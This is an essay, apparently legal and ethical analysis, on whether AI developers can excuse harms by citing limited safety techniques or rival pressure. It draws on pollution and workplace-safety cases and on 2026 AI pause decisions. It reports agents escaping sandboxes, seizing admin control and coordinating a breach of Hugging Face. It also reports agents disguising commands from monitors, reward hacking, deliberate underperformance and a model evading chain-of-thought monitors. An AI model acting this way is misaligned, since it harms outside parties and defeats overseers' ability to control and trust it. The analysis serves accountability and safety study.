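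The judges assumed that Patsy Lance's allegations were true, without finding that they were, because Wyeth had asked them to dismiss the claim even if the allegations were true. They recognised that such a claim would be harder to sustain if the drug was still approved and doctors still prescribed it. According to the law firm Rieders Travis, they noted that the usual requirement of a reasonable alternative design had not been extended to prescription drugs.

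A court applying *Lance* to an AI model would have to consider harm to people who don't use it. A drug that harms most patients can still pass Pennsylvania's test if it helps a few, but an AI model could help every user and still be too dangerous to release because of what it might do to others. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability for AI partly because product liability concentrates on consumers' interests.

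### The car makers' deadline

Legislators can order companies to find a safe design when they don't have one. In 1970, the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require car makers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. Nobody had a car that could do this reliably. Congress based the figures on estimates of how clean the air had to be, rather than on what engineers could build.

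It had some reason to distrust the industry's account of what was possible. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused the main car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled the case without admitting the charge. If the accusation was true, they were partly responsible for their own inability to control pollution.

The Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant a one-year extension, but only to a company that had made every effort in good faith and could show that the technology wasn't available. The companies applied, and Ernest Starkman, a vice-president of General Motors, warned that production might stop completely if the company had to put catalytic converters on all its 1975 models. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused the extension.

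In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington told Ruckelshaus to reconsider his refusal to grant an extension. The companies had produced evidence that they couldn't comply, and Ruckelshaus had predicted that they could, even though no test car had met the limits after the required 50,000 miles. Judge Harold Leventhal thought wrongly refusing the extension would be worse than wrongly granting it, because a refusal might force companies to stop selling cars and put many people out of work, while an extension would make the air somewhat dirtier for a while. Ruckelshaus therefore needed better support for his prediction.

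Leventhal's method would often give the opposite result for AI. If a regulator wrongly delays a model's release by a year, the public loses a year of its benefits, but the harm from wrongly allowing a release may be impossible to undo and much greater than a year of slightly dirtier air.

Ruckelshaus granted the extension in April 1973 but set demanding interim limits. Most 1975 cars had catalytic converters, and production did not stop. Fuel economy improved, partly because engineers no longer had to control emissions by tuning engines in ways that wasted fuel. After further delays, the full hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981.

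Catalysts that could remove enough of all three pollutants at once weren't ready, and in 1977 Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxides limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0 gram, starting in 1981. New cars nationwide began to meet the original limit in the 1994 model year, eighteen years late.

### A power company and a plastics industry

The Supreme Court considered another claim of impossibility in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976). Union Electric ran three coal-fired power stations around St Louis that exceeded Missouri's sulphur dioxide limits. It said that low-sulphur coal was scarce, the equipment for cleaning its smoke was unreliable, and compliance would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the EPA could not reject a state's plan on such grounds, because Congress had meant to force companies to develop controls that might look infeasible when the limits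 were set.

The company could still make its argument to Missouri by asking for more time or a different limit. The decision also did not guarantee that the equipment would be installed. Labadie, the largest of the three stations, still had no scrubbers to remove sulphur from its smoke in the early 2020s, though it had reduced its emissions by switching to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

The plastics industry changed much faster. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers at its factory in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a very rare liver cancer. They had worked with vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC. By October the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had reduced the legal limit in factory air from 500 parts per million to an average of 1 part per million over a working day.

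Manufacturers said they could not meet the new limit. A study for the industry estimated that as many as 2.2 million people would lose their jobs if PVC production shut down. In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. OSHA* (1975), a federal appeals court upheld the limit. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice sitting on the case, wrote that manufacturers needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities". He noted that they had also called a temporary limit of 50 parts per million impossible, and then made great improvements within weeks.

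He was right. Within about two years, most factories met the limit. Engineers sealed leaks, automated the cleaning of the tanks, and found better ways to strip leftover gas out of the plastic, which let them reuse the gas. OSHA's consultants had expected the industry to spend about $1 billion. In 1995 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported that it had spent between $228 million and $278 million, roughly a quarter of the forecast.

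Vinyl chloride isn't a typical case, though people who think industry always exaggerates costs often cite it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with results for 28 regulations. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 and too low for only 3. But estimates of the cost per unit of pollution or danger removed were often accurate, and for ordinary EPA and OSHA rules they were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules had achieved less than officials expected.

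### When a demand produces the means

These cases give good reason to doubt a company that treats its inability as permanent. The car makers may have been right that they couldn't meet the hydrocarbon limit in 1975, but they could meet it in 1980. Their ability depended on how long they had, how much they spent and what would happen if they failed. When an AI developer says "no technique exists", that also reflects the research that it and others have done so far.

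But nobody can make a technology appear just by requiring it. In 1990 California ordered the largest car makers to make 2% of the new cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, which meant selling battery cars. A panel of experts found that good enough batteries would not be ready by then, and in 1996 the state dropped the requirement for 1998 and the next few years. By 2023 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were emission-free, so the technology did arrive, but long after the first deadline.

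The demands that succeeded quickly were close to what engineers could already do. Companies had been fitting catalysts to forklift trucks since the 1950s, and PVC manufacturers understood their own leaks. Companies also had a strong reason to comply. The Clean Air Act set a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the rules, more than most cars cost.

The demand must also fall on people who can do the work. A 2007 law required American oil refiners to use rapidly growing amounts of fuel made from woody plants and crop waste, including 500 million gallons in 2012. The refiners depended on other companies to invent a cheap way of making it, and those companies produced almost none. The EPA cut the requirement to less than 9 million gallons, but even that was far more than the refiners could buy. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the reduced figure, noting that the refiners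 had no power to make the fuel producers succeed. AI developers are much better placed to do the work demanded of them than the refiners were, because they employ many of the people who understand their models.

Measurement may be a bigger problem for AI than for cars or factories. An inspector could measure a car's emissions in grams per mile on a test rig, or sample a factory's air, though even these tests can be cheated. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in millions of its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. If nobody can tell a safe model from one that merely behaves well under testing, a law that requires safety may produce models that pass the tests without being safe.

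Finally, people need protection while they wait for better technology. OSHA let factories rely partly on respirators until they had better equipment, so workers had some protection from the start. The car makers' extensions came with no such protection, so people in smoggy cities breathed the extra pollution. Congress accepted this because millions of people already depended on cars. Nobody yet depends on an unreleased model, so its developer can wait to release it until it has a better technique.

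## How limited AI safety techniques are, and how far developers made them so

A developer that pleads that it was unable to do more is claiming that nobody could have made its system safer with the techniques available at the time. As of late 2026, that is true of some dangers. But in the best-documented incident of the year, the developer already had a technique that would probably have helped and wasn't using it where it was needed.

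Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the available techniques with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They concluded that "no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable". That alone proves little, since seat belts sometimes fail too, but engineers can measure how often seat belts fail. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can yet give a robust figure for how reliably an AI system will avoid a particular kind of harm.

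### Training and testing

Developers teach a model to behave well mainly by rewarding answers that human raters like. This instils useful behaviour, but raters make mistakes and enjoy being told they are right, so a model can learn to flatter or mislead them. The model may also stop behaving well in situations unlike those in its training. Training can make harmful behaviour rarer, but no one can be sure from training alone that it has gone.

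Newer models seem to behave better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal coding work. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the detector may have missed some misbehaviour. Halving the rate also doesn't necessarily halve the harm, because if people give Astra three times as many tasks, the number of serious incidents will rise by 50%.

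Testing a model before release can prove that it has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. In a study described by Bengio and colleagues, models trained to sound warmer were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Models have also become better at recognising tests, and in experiments some have deliberately done worse than they could. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform deliberately, its monitors didn't catch it.

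In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They added safeguards and released the models. Whether that was careful enough depends on how well the safeguards work.

### Filters and monitors

Bengio and colleagues consider filters, which block dangerous requests and answers, very effective against accidents and misuse, although some attacks still get past them. They also report that attempts to defeat developers' safeguards succeed less often than before but still relatively often. OpenAI says that Astra resists such attempts much better than Sol did, but its overview gives no failure rate.

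Even a low failure rate can leave a determined attacker with good odds. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that someone who tries 100 times will succeed at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A developer can improve these odds by banning people after a few failed attempts, but only if somebody, or some other program, is watching.

Developers therefore monitor what a model does and, increasingly, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes while working out what to do. This reasoning has often shown that a model was cheating. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves.

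The technique has since become less reliable, at least for OpenAI's newest model. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability, roughly how much incriminating information a model's reasoning contains when it misbehaves. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's documentation for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models. Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, scoring 60.9% against Sol's 16.1%, according to Forkast. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage without setting them off.

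OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide things, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. A monitor can still catch a model that doesn't try to hide what it is doing. But the absence of alarms is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it was for Sol.

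### The attack on Hugging Face

When developers want to measure a dangerous ability, they isolate the model in a "sandbox", a computing environment that is supposed to have no way out. Isolation can protect people even when training has failed and the filters are off, but it depends on the walls. In the July 2026 hacking test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents got out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

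| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software. Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alarm went off. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | The service stopped working. Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and they shut it down. |
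| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with a rebuilt service. |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm led OpenAI to discover its part in the attack. |

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

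Existing techniques could not have prevented some of what went wrong. The agents used previously unknown flaws in the supply service, which nobody could have repaired in advance. No known training method reliably stops a model from cheating at its task, and OpenAI finds such cheating in all of today's leading models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes secure infrastructure for evaluations among its topics, so isolation is still partly a research problem.

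However, engineers have long known that any barrier may have a flaw they haven't found, so they add others. If two barriers each fail in one test out of 100, and their failures are independent, both will fail together in one test out of 10,000. But the second barrier adds nothing if whatever breaks the first also breaks the second. OpenAI now accepts that it needs several independent barriers. On 5 July it already knew that its agents could find new flaws in the service and take it over, yet it restarted the tests two days later with the same kind of service in place.

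OpenAI had also left some protections off. It had a good reason to remove the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to test how well they could hack. In later experiments, the software and instructions from its commercial products made agents over a hundred times less likely to attack systems they should not attack. If that reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and they might have achieved very little without the others.

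The need to measure hacking ability doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since staff can read a model's reasoning without stopping it from doing its best. OpenAI already did this for its employees' coding work but had paid less attention to research runs. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That system may recognise the attack more easily than an earlier one would have, because OpenAI refined its methods after studying it. But the agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the program that scored them, which should have made detection easier.

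OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June without any monitor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In June, the staff on duty may reasonably have thought that suspicious network activity was normal for a hacking test. They no longer had that explanation on 5 July, when they found an administrator account that no employee had created.

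In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he strongly believes that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". He is probably right, but negligence doesn't require malicious intent.

OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew and when. METR did not examine the company's investigation or planned repairs, or check the claims in its report. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. The two accounts may describe different records, but if they describe the same ones, monitors that watch an agent's actions are easier to fool than OpenAI suggests.

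Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company had disclosed that its models breached three outside organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. When a sandbox fails only because it was misconfigured, the developer had the technique it needed but applied it badly. Mistakes are bound to happen in complicated systems, but a developer can look for them before it starts a dangerous test.

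### Where developers caused the shortage themselves

A developer's inability excuses it less if the developer helped cause it. OpenAI's investigation provides an unusually clear example. While OpenAI was training the model that led the attack, agents sometimes earned rewards by copying a hidden answer or breaking into parts of the system they weren't supposed to use. Both behaviours became more common over training runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent.

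It then gave its agents a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to look for a way out.

OpenAI didn't intend any of this. It says, plausibly, that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution, and that it is hard to distinguish cheating from a clever shortcut. But if OpenAI can't reliably stop such a model from cheating, as it says, that is partly because its own training strengthened the habit.

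Astra may be another example. OpenAI built it as a looped transformer, which can pass its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of its reasoning can happen where nobody can read it. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed because they feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

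If the design made Astra harder to monitor, OpenAI traded some of a safety technique's effectiveness for efficiency. OpenAI can answer that it tested for the loss, published the result and now monitors all of Astra's work with outside tools, at considerable expense. These are real precautions, but they make up for the loss only if the monitors still catch enough of what matters.

There is much less evidence about money and staff. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and people disagree about what to count, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled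 to get computing power. This doesn't show what the team would have discovered with more, but a company that promises resources for a problem and then withholds them has weak grounds for saying the problem can't be solved.

Developers may have shortened their tests too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work quicker. In *Raine*, the parents allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. No court has ruled on that allegation, and OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

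Bengio and colleagues explain why a company might underinvest in safety even if everyone there cares about it. Much of the harm falls on outsiders, so the company suffers only part of it, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

### How quickly effort produces techniques

How much developers invested matters less if more effort would have achieved nothing. But a study that Anthropic researchers co-wrote suggests that quite modest effort achieves a lot on some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

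For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and shared the result with the others. To score a method on a benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score it had closed:

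share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score on a benchmark rises from 0.60 to 0.70, it has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed. With two benchmarks, shares of 40% and 10% would give √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A method that raised the score on one benchmark and left the other unchanged would score zero, so agents couldn't succeed by working on only one.

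The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues had asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas for reducing seven of the faults, and in every case the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

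An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computer that trained the small model. Running five agents for 48 hours would therefore cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 a human researcher would earn in eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour. A developer with billions of dollars can't easily claim that such work is too expensive.

The reductions were only partial, though. For comparison with weaker versions of their system, Chen and colleagues used two runs of the full system against flattery, which closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. They also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents had to be watched, because 39 of their 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

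In a separate trial, an agent running on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it brought the early version's score on an automated test of all ten faults to 65%. The version that Anthropic released, after full safety training, scored 72%. The agent was working directly towards a high score on that test, so the comparison probably makes its work look better than it was.

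All of this depends on being able to measure the fault. Chen and colleagues chose these ten faults partly because benchmarks for them existed. If a fault is new or very rare, or appears only after days of independent work, the agents have no benchmark to work towards or must wait a long time for each result. The researchers worry that safety may then improve more slowly than ability. So their study undermines a developer's claim that it can't fix a fault mainly when the fault is familiar. Other faults have to be found and measured first, and nobody can say how long that will take.

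### Whether safety research needs the most powerful models

*Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) offers one answer to the charge that developers should have solved these problems before building such powerful systems. In it, Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such systems to study. If so, a developer that stopped at weaker models might never develop the missing techniques.

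This argument has some merit. Chen and colleagues expect that some faults too minor to seem worth testing in today's models could become dangerous in stronger ones. Their automated researchers were themselves powerful models. It is also hard to see how anyone could have learned from much weaker agents that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on a message board.

But the argument supports building a model to study it, not selling it to the public. A virologist may need a live virus to develop a vaccine, but that gives her no reason to release it from the laboratory. Developers must also contain their research models securely. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only, and it still harmed another company.

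The argument also doesn't apply to every problem. Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments used models small enough for a university to run. Where researchers need the strongest models, Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't get them, because companies keep them to themselves and few others can afford to build one. A developer that relies on this argument has a reason to give independent researchers access, as OpenAI did after the attack.

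### Which inabilities could excuse

Developers' best excuse is that none of them can show that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well everywhere, and spending more this year might not have changed that. It would be unfair to blame a developer for lacking such proof if it had seriously tried to find it, but that doesn't excuse a release that could be justified only with such proof.

A developer can be excused once for not knowing about a particular software flaw. OpenAI discovered this one in July, so it could not have repaired it in May. After 5 July, OpenAI was more like the surgeon in *Hall v. Hilbun*, who had to give his nurses more careful instructions because he knew their limits. It knew that its agents could defeat the service, which was a reason to keep the tests switched off until another safeguard was in place.

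Inability doesn't excuse a developer for failing to extend a monitor to the dangerous tests or for setting up a sandbox wrongly. If the developer in the earlier invented example doesn't use some known techniques, its real yearly risk is between 0.5% and 2%, so it can't defend a release by citing the 0.5% figure.

It is harder to judge how far OpenAI is responsible for Astra's less readable reasoning. If every design of similar ability would have been equally hard to monitor, OpenAI could say it was unable to avoid the problem. If a slightly slower or more expensive design would have kept the reasoning readable, OpenAI chose not to use it and has to defend that choice. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because the evidence is inside the company.

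That is a reason to make developers prove their inability, as the Court of Appeal required of the National Coal Board in *Edwards*. Outsiders would need to check the proof. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and to assess whether the planned repairs would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If a developer refused one, others would have little reason to believe its claims of inability, even if they were true.

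## Whether a developer can hold back when rivals go ahead

Developers rarely deny that they could keep a model to themselves. They more often reply that it would be pointless, and the argument usually runs as follows:

1. If a careful developer withholds a dangerous model, a rival will soon release one that is at least as dangerous.
2. So withholding the model protects nobody.
3. It also costs the developer money and influence, which pass to companies that care less about safety.
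4. Nobody has a duty to make a costly sacrifice that protects nobody.

The duty not to release an unsafe model exists to protect people, so if this argument worked, the duty would have no purpose. Some people go further and say that competition leaves a developer no choice, which is a claim about what the developer is able to do and needs a separate answer.

### "We have no choice"

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), the political philosopher David Estlund separates what people can't do from what they won't do. On his account, a person is able to do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. A professor will almost certainly never dance like a chicken in front of his lecture class, but he is able to. By the same test, a man who dumps his rubbish at the roadside can't excuse himself by saying he is too selfish to take it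 home.

An AI company passes this test easily. If its directors decided not to release a model and stuck to that decision, the model would stay unreleased. A chief executive may have less power, since the directors could replace one who refused to release anything, but the company as a whole can hold back.

Holding back might ruin the company, though. Suppose every haulage firm in a region overloads its lorries, and an honest haulier can't make a profit unless he does the same. He can still load his lorries properly, even if he then has to close. The threat of closure may be a reason to blame him less if he overloads them, and it is certainly a reason for the police to stop his competitors, but most people would think it doesn't entitle him to endanger other drivers.

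No developer can keep dangerous models out of the world by itself, so under the principle that "ought implies can", none has a duty to do so alone. A developer's duty is only not to release an unsafe model, and it can fulfil that duty whatever its rivals do.

### Professor Procrastinate

A developer may accept all this and still argue from what people will actually do. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such predictions change what a person ought to do, and often discuss a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate, the best person for the job, to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, which he has time to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing prevents him. That is the worst outcome, because if he declines,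 the editor will find someone else to write a decent review.

Jackson and Pargetter conclude that the professor ought to decline. Their view, actualism, compares what would actually happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. They object that actualism lets people escape duties by being lazy. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that he also ought to accept and write the review, so he can still be criticized for not doing both. Possibilism also has an awkward result, since it implies that he ought to accept even when he knows that the book will then go unreviewed.

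The same problem arises for a developer that doubts its own resolve. Perhaps the best course would be to build a very powerful model, study it in a secure laboratory, and release it only when it is safe. But the developer may know that, once it had the model, it would give in to its investors and release it too early. Possibilists would tell it to build the model and keep it in the laboratory until it is safe. Actualists would tell it not to build the model at all. So if a developer's predicted weakness affects what it ought to do, it can be a reason to do less.

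A developer might also have a reason not to pause if it predicts that it would lose its nerve after a month and restart in a rush with worse safeguards. But the professor can ask the editor to call him every week, and a developer can give outsiders control over when it restarts. Both sides should agree that anyone who can take such a step ought to consider it before using weakness as an excuse.

Possibilists and actualists disagree only about a person's own future choices, so the professor case doesn't settle what to do about other people's failings. If the professor knows that a colleague will never write the review, he has to plan accordingly. A developer may similarly treat its rivals' behaviour as a fact about its situation, if it has good evidence of what they will do and allows for how they would react to its own decision.

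However, its rivals are making predictions too. Suppose three companies would each hold back if the other two did, but each expects the others to release. All three therefore release, and their predictions come true. As a group, the companies are in the professor's position, because they could take the best course and fail to only because of their own choices.

### "Someone else would have done it"

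Even if a developer is right that rivals would go ahead anyway, in ordinary life that is a poor excuse. A hired killer doesn't escape blame because another killer would have taken the job. Courts have rejected a similar excuse in cases about fires. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another and destroyed a man's property. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable even though either fire alone would have destroyed the property. If two people who started fires could each avoid liability because the other's fire would have done the same damage, the owner would recover nothing.

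The excuse is strongest when the other person would do more harm. Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. Williams used the case against utilitarianism, which he thought gave too little weight to George's own commitments. But a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can say that George should take the job and work slowly.

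The earlier invented example can show when this reasoning applies to a release. If the careful developer's public release had the whole market, it would have a 0.5% chance each year of causing the $10 billion loss. Suppose a less careful rival's model would have a 1% chance under the same condition. If both companies release, each gets half the users and each model's risk halves, so the combined risk is about 0.75% a year.

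| | Rival releases | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer releases | 0.75% | 0.5% |
| Careful developer holds back | 1% | 0% |

If the rival is certain to release its model, the careful developer reduces the danger by releasing one too, because this draws users away from a worse model. Holding back would then do harm, so the argument from rivals could be put more strongly.

Suppose the rival might hold back, and let p be the chance that it releases. The yearly risk is then p × 1% if the developer holds back, and p × 0.75% + (1 − p) × 0.5% if the developer releases. These risks are equal when p is two thirds, so the developer should be more than two thirds sure that its rival will release before relying on this argument.

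That calculation assumes that the developer's decision has no effect on its rival. Suppose the rival has a 70% chance of releasing if the developer holds back, but 90% if the developer releases, because the rival fears losing customers. The risk is then 0.7% if the developer holds back and 0.725% if it releases, so holding back is slightly safer. Competition may also lower prices and increase the total use of AI. If the two models together attracted over a third more use than the rival's alone, the careful developer's release would add to the danger even if the rival was certain to go ahead.

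The less careful company can't use the argument, because its release raises the risk from 0.5% to 0.75% if the careful developer releases and from zero to 1% if it doesn't. Only a company that is really safer than the rival it displaces can claim to reduce the danger. Most companies probably believe they are safer, so I would want someone outside the company to make the comparison.

Even a sound version of the argument doesn't fully explain the case where both companies release. The risk is then seven and a half times the example's tolerable level of 0.1%, and the companies could have prevented that by holding back together.

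### What the companies have promised

Two leading companies have written a form of this argument into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, originally committed the company not to train or release models above certain levels of ability without specified safeguards. Even before this year, the pledge had an exception. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

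Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause when safeguards are inadequate. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped on its own.

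Chris Painter of METR worried, in the same article, that without fixed thresholds the danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. The condition about a lead also creates a problem in a close race. If the four leading companies all had this policy and were within a few months of each other, none would ever have to pause, even if all four thought their models unsafe. A developer well ahead of its rivals, by contrast, can delay without losing much, and its delay does some good because nobody else can fill the gap for a while.

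OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company will not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a "Critical" model, it requires safeguards during development as well. But the April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

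These conditions answer some objections to the argument from rivals. OpenAI can't rely on a guess about what a rival may do, and it has to consider whether its own model would add to the danger. But it makes these judgements itself, and its standard could still fall to just above that of the least careful company with a comparable model. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so it may drop the clause.

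### The pauses of 2026

Developers did hold back several times in 2026, once because the government made them.

| Month | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| June | Access to Anthropic's most advanced models, on Washington's orders | Nearly three weeks |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by reward) of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
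| August | Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days |
| October | The planned public release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported when OpenAI shelved it |

The August pauses at OpenAI followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI vice-president Amelia Glaese said staff could not continue their work until the training runs met the new requirements. Anthropic described its own pause in a post of 31 August. The company had also stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities.

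OpenAI began its September pause after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October.

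It is harder to know whether those repairs are sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

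OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of a company withholding a finished model. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release it in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI has disclosed some of the drawbacks of its caution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted its limits on Astra will also block some legitimate work on finding and repairing security flaws. In November OpenAI said that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that this slowed releases. The company has not said how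 much revenue it lost.

During the 11 days in September when OpenAI's training was stopped, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. The timing shows why a company might be afraid to pause for much longer. It isn't evidence that either rival took advantage of the pause, since both had presumably planned their launches beforehand.

The pause could still do some good despite the launches. OpenAI had paused because its agents were getting out of its computers. If it prevents such an escape, the people whose systems those agents would have attacked are safer, regardless of what Google releases. The argument that rivals will go ahead anyway is strongest for misuse, because a criminal who can't use one company's model may use another's. It is much weaker for accidents, because a second company's escaped agents add to the harm done by the first company's.

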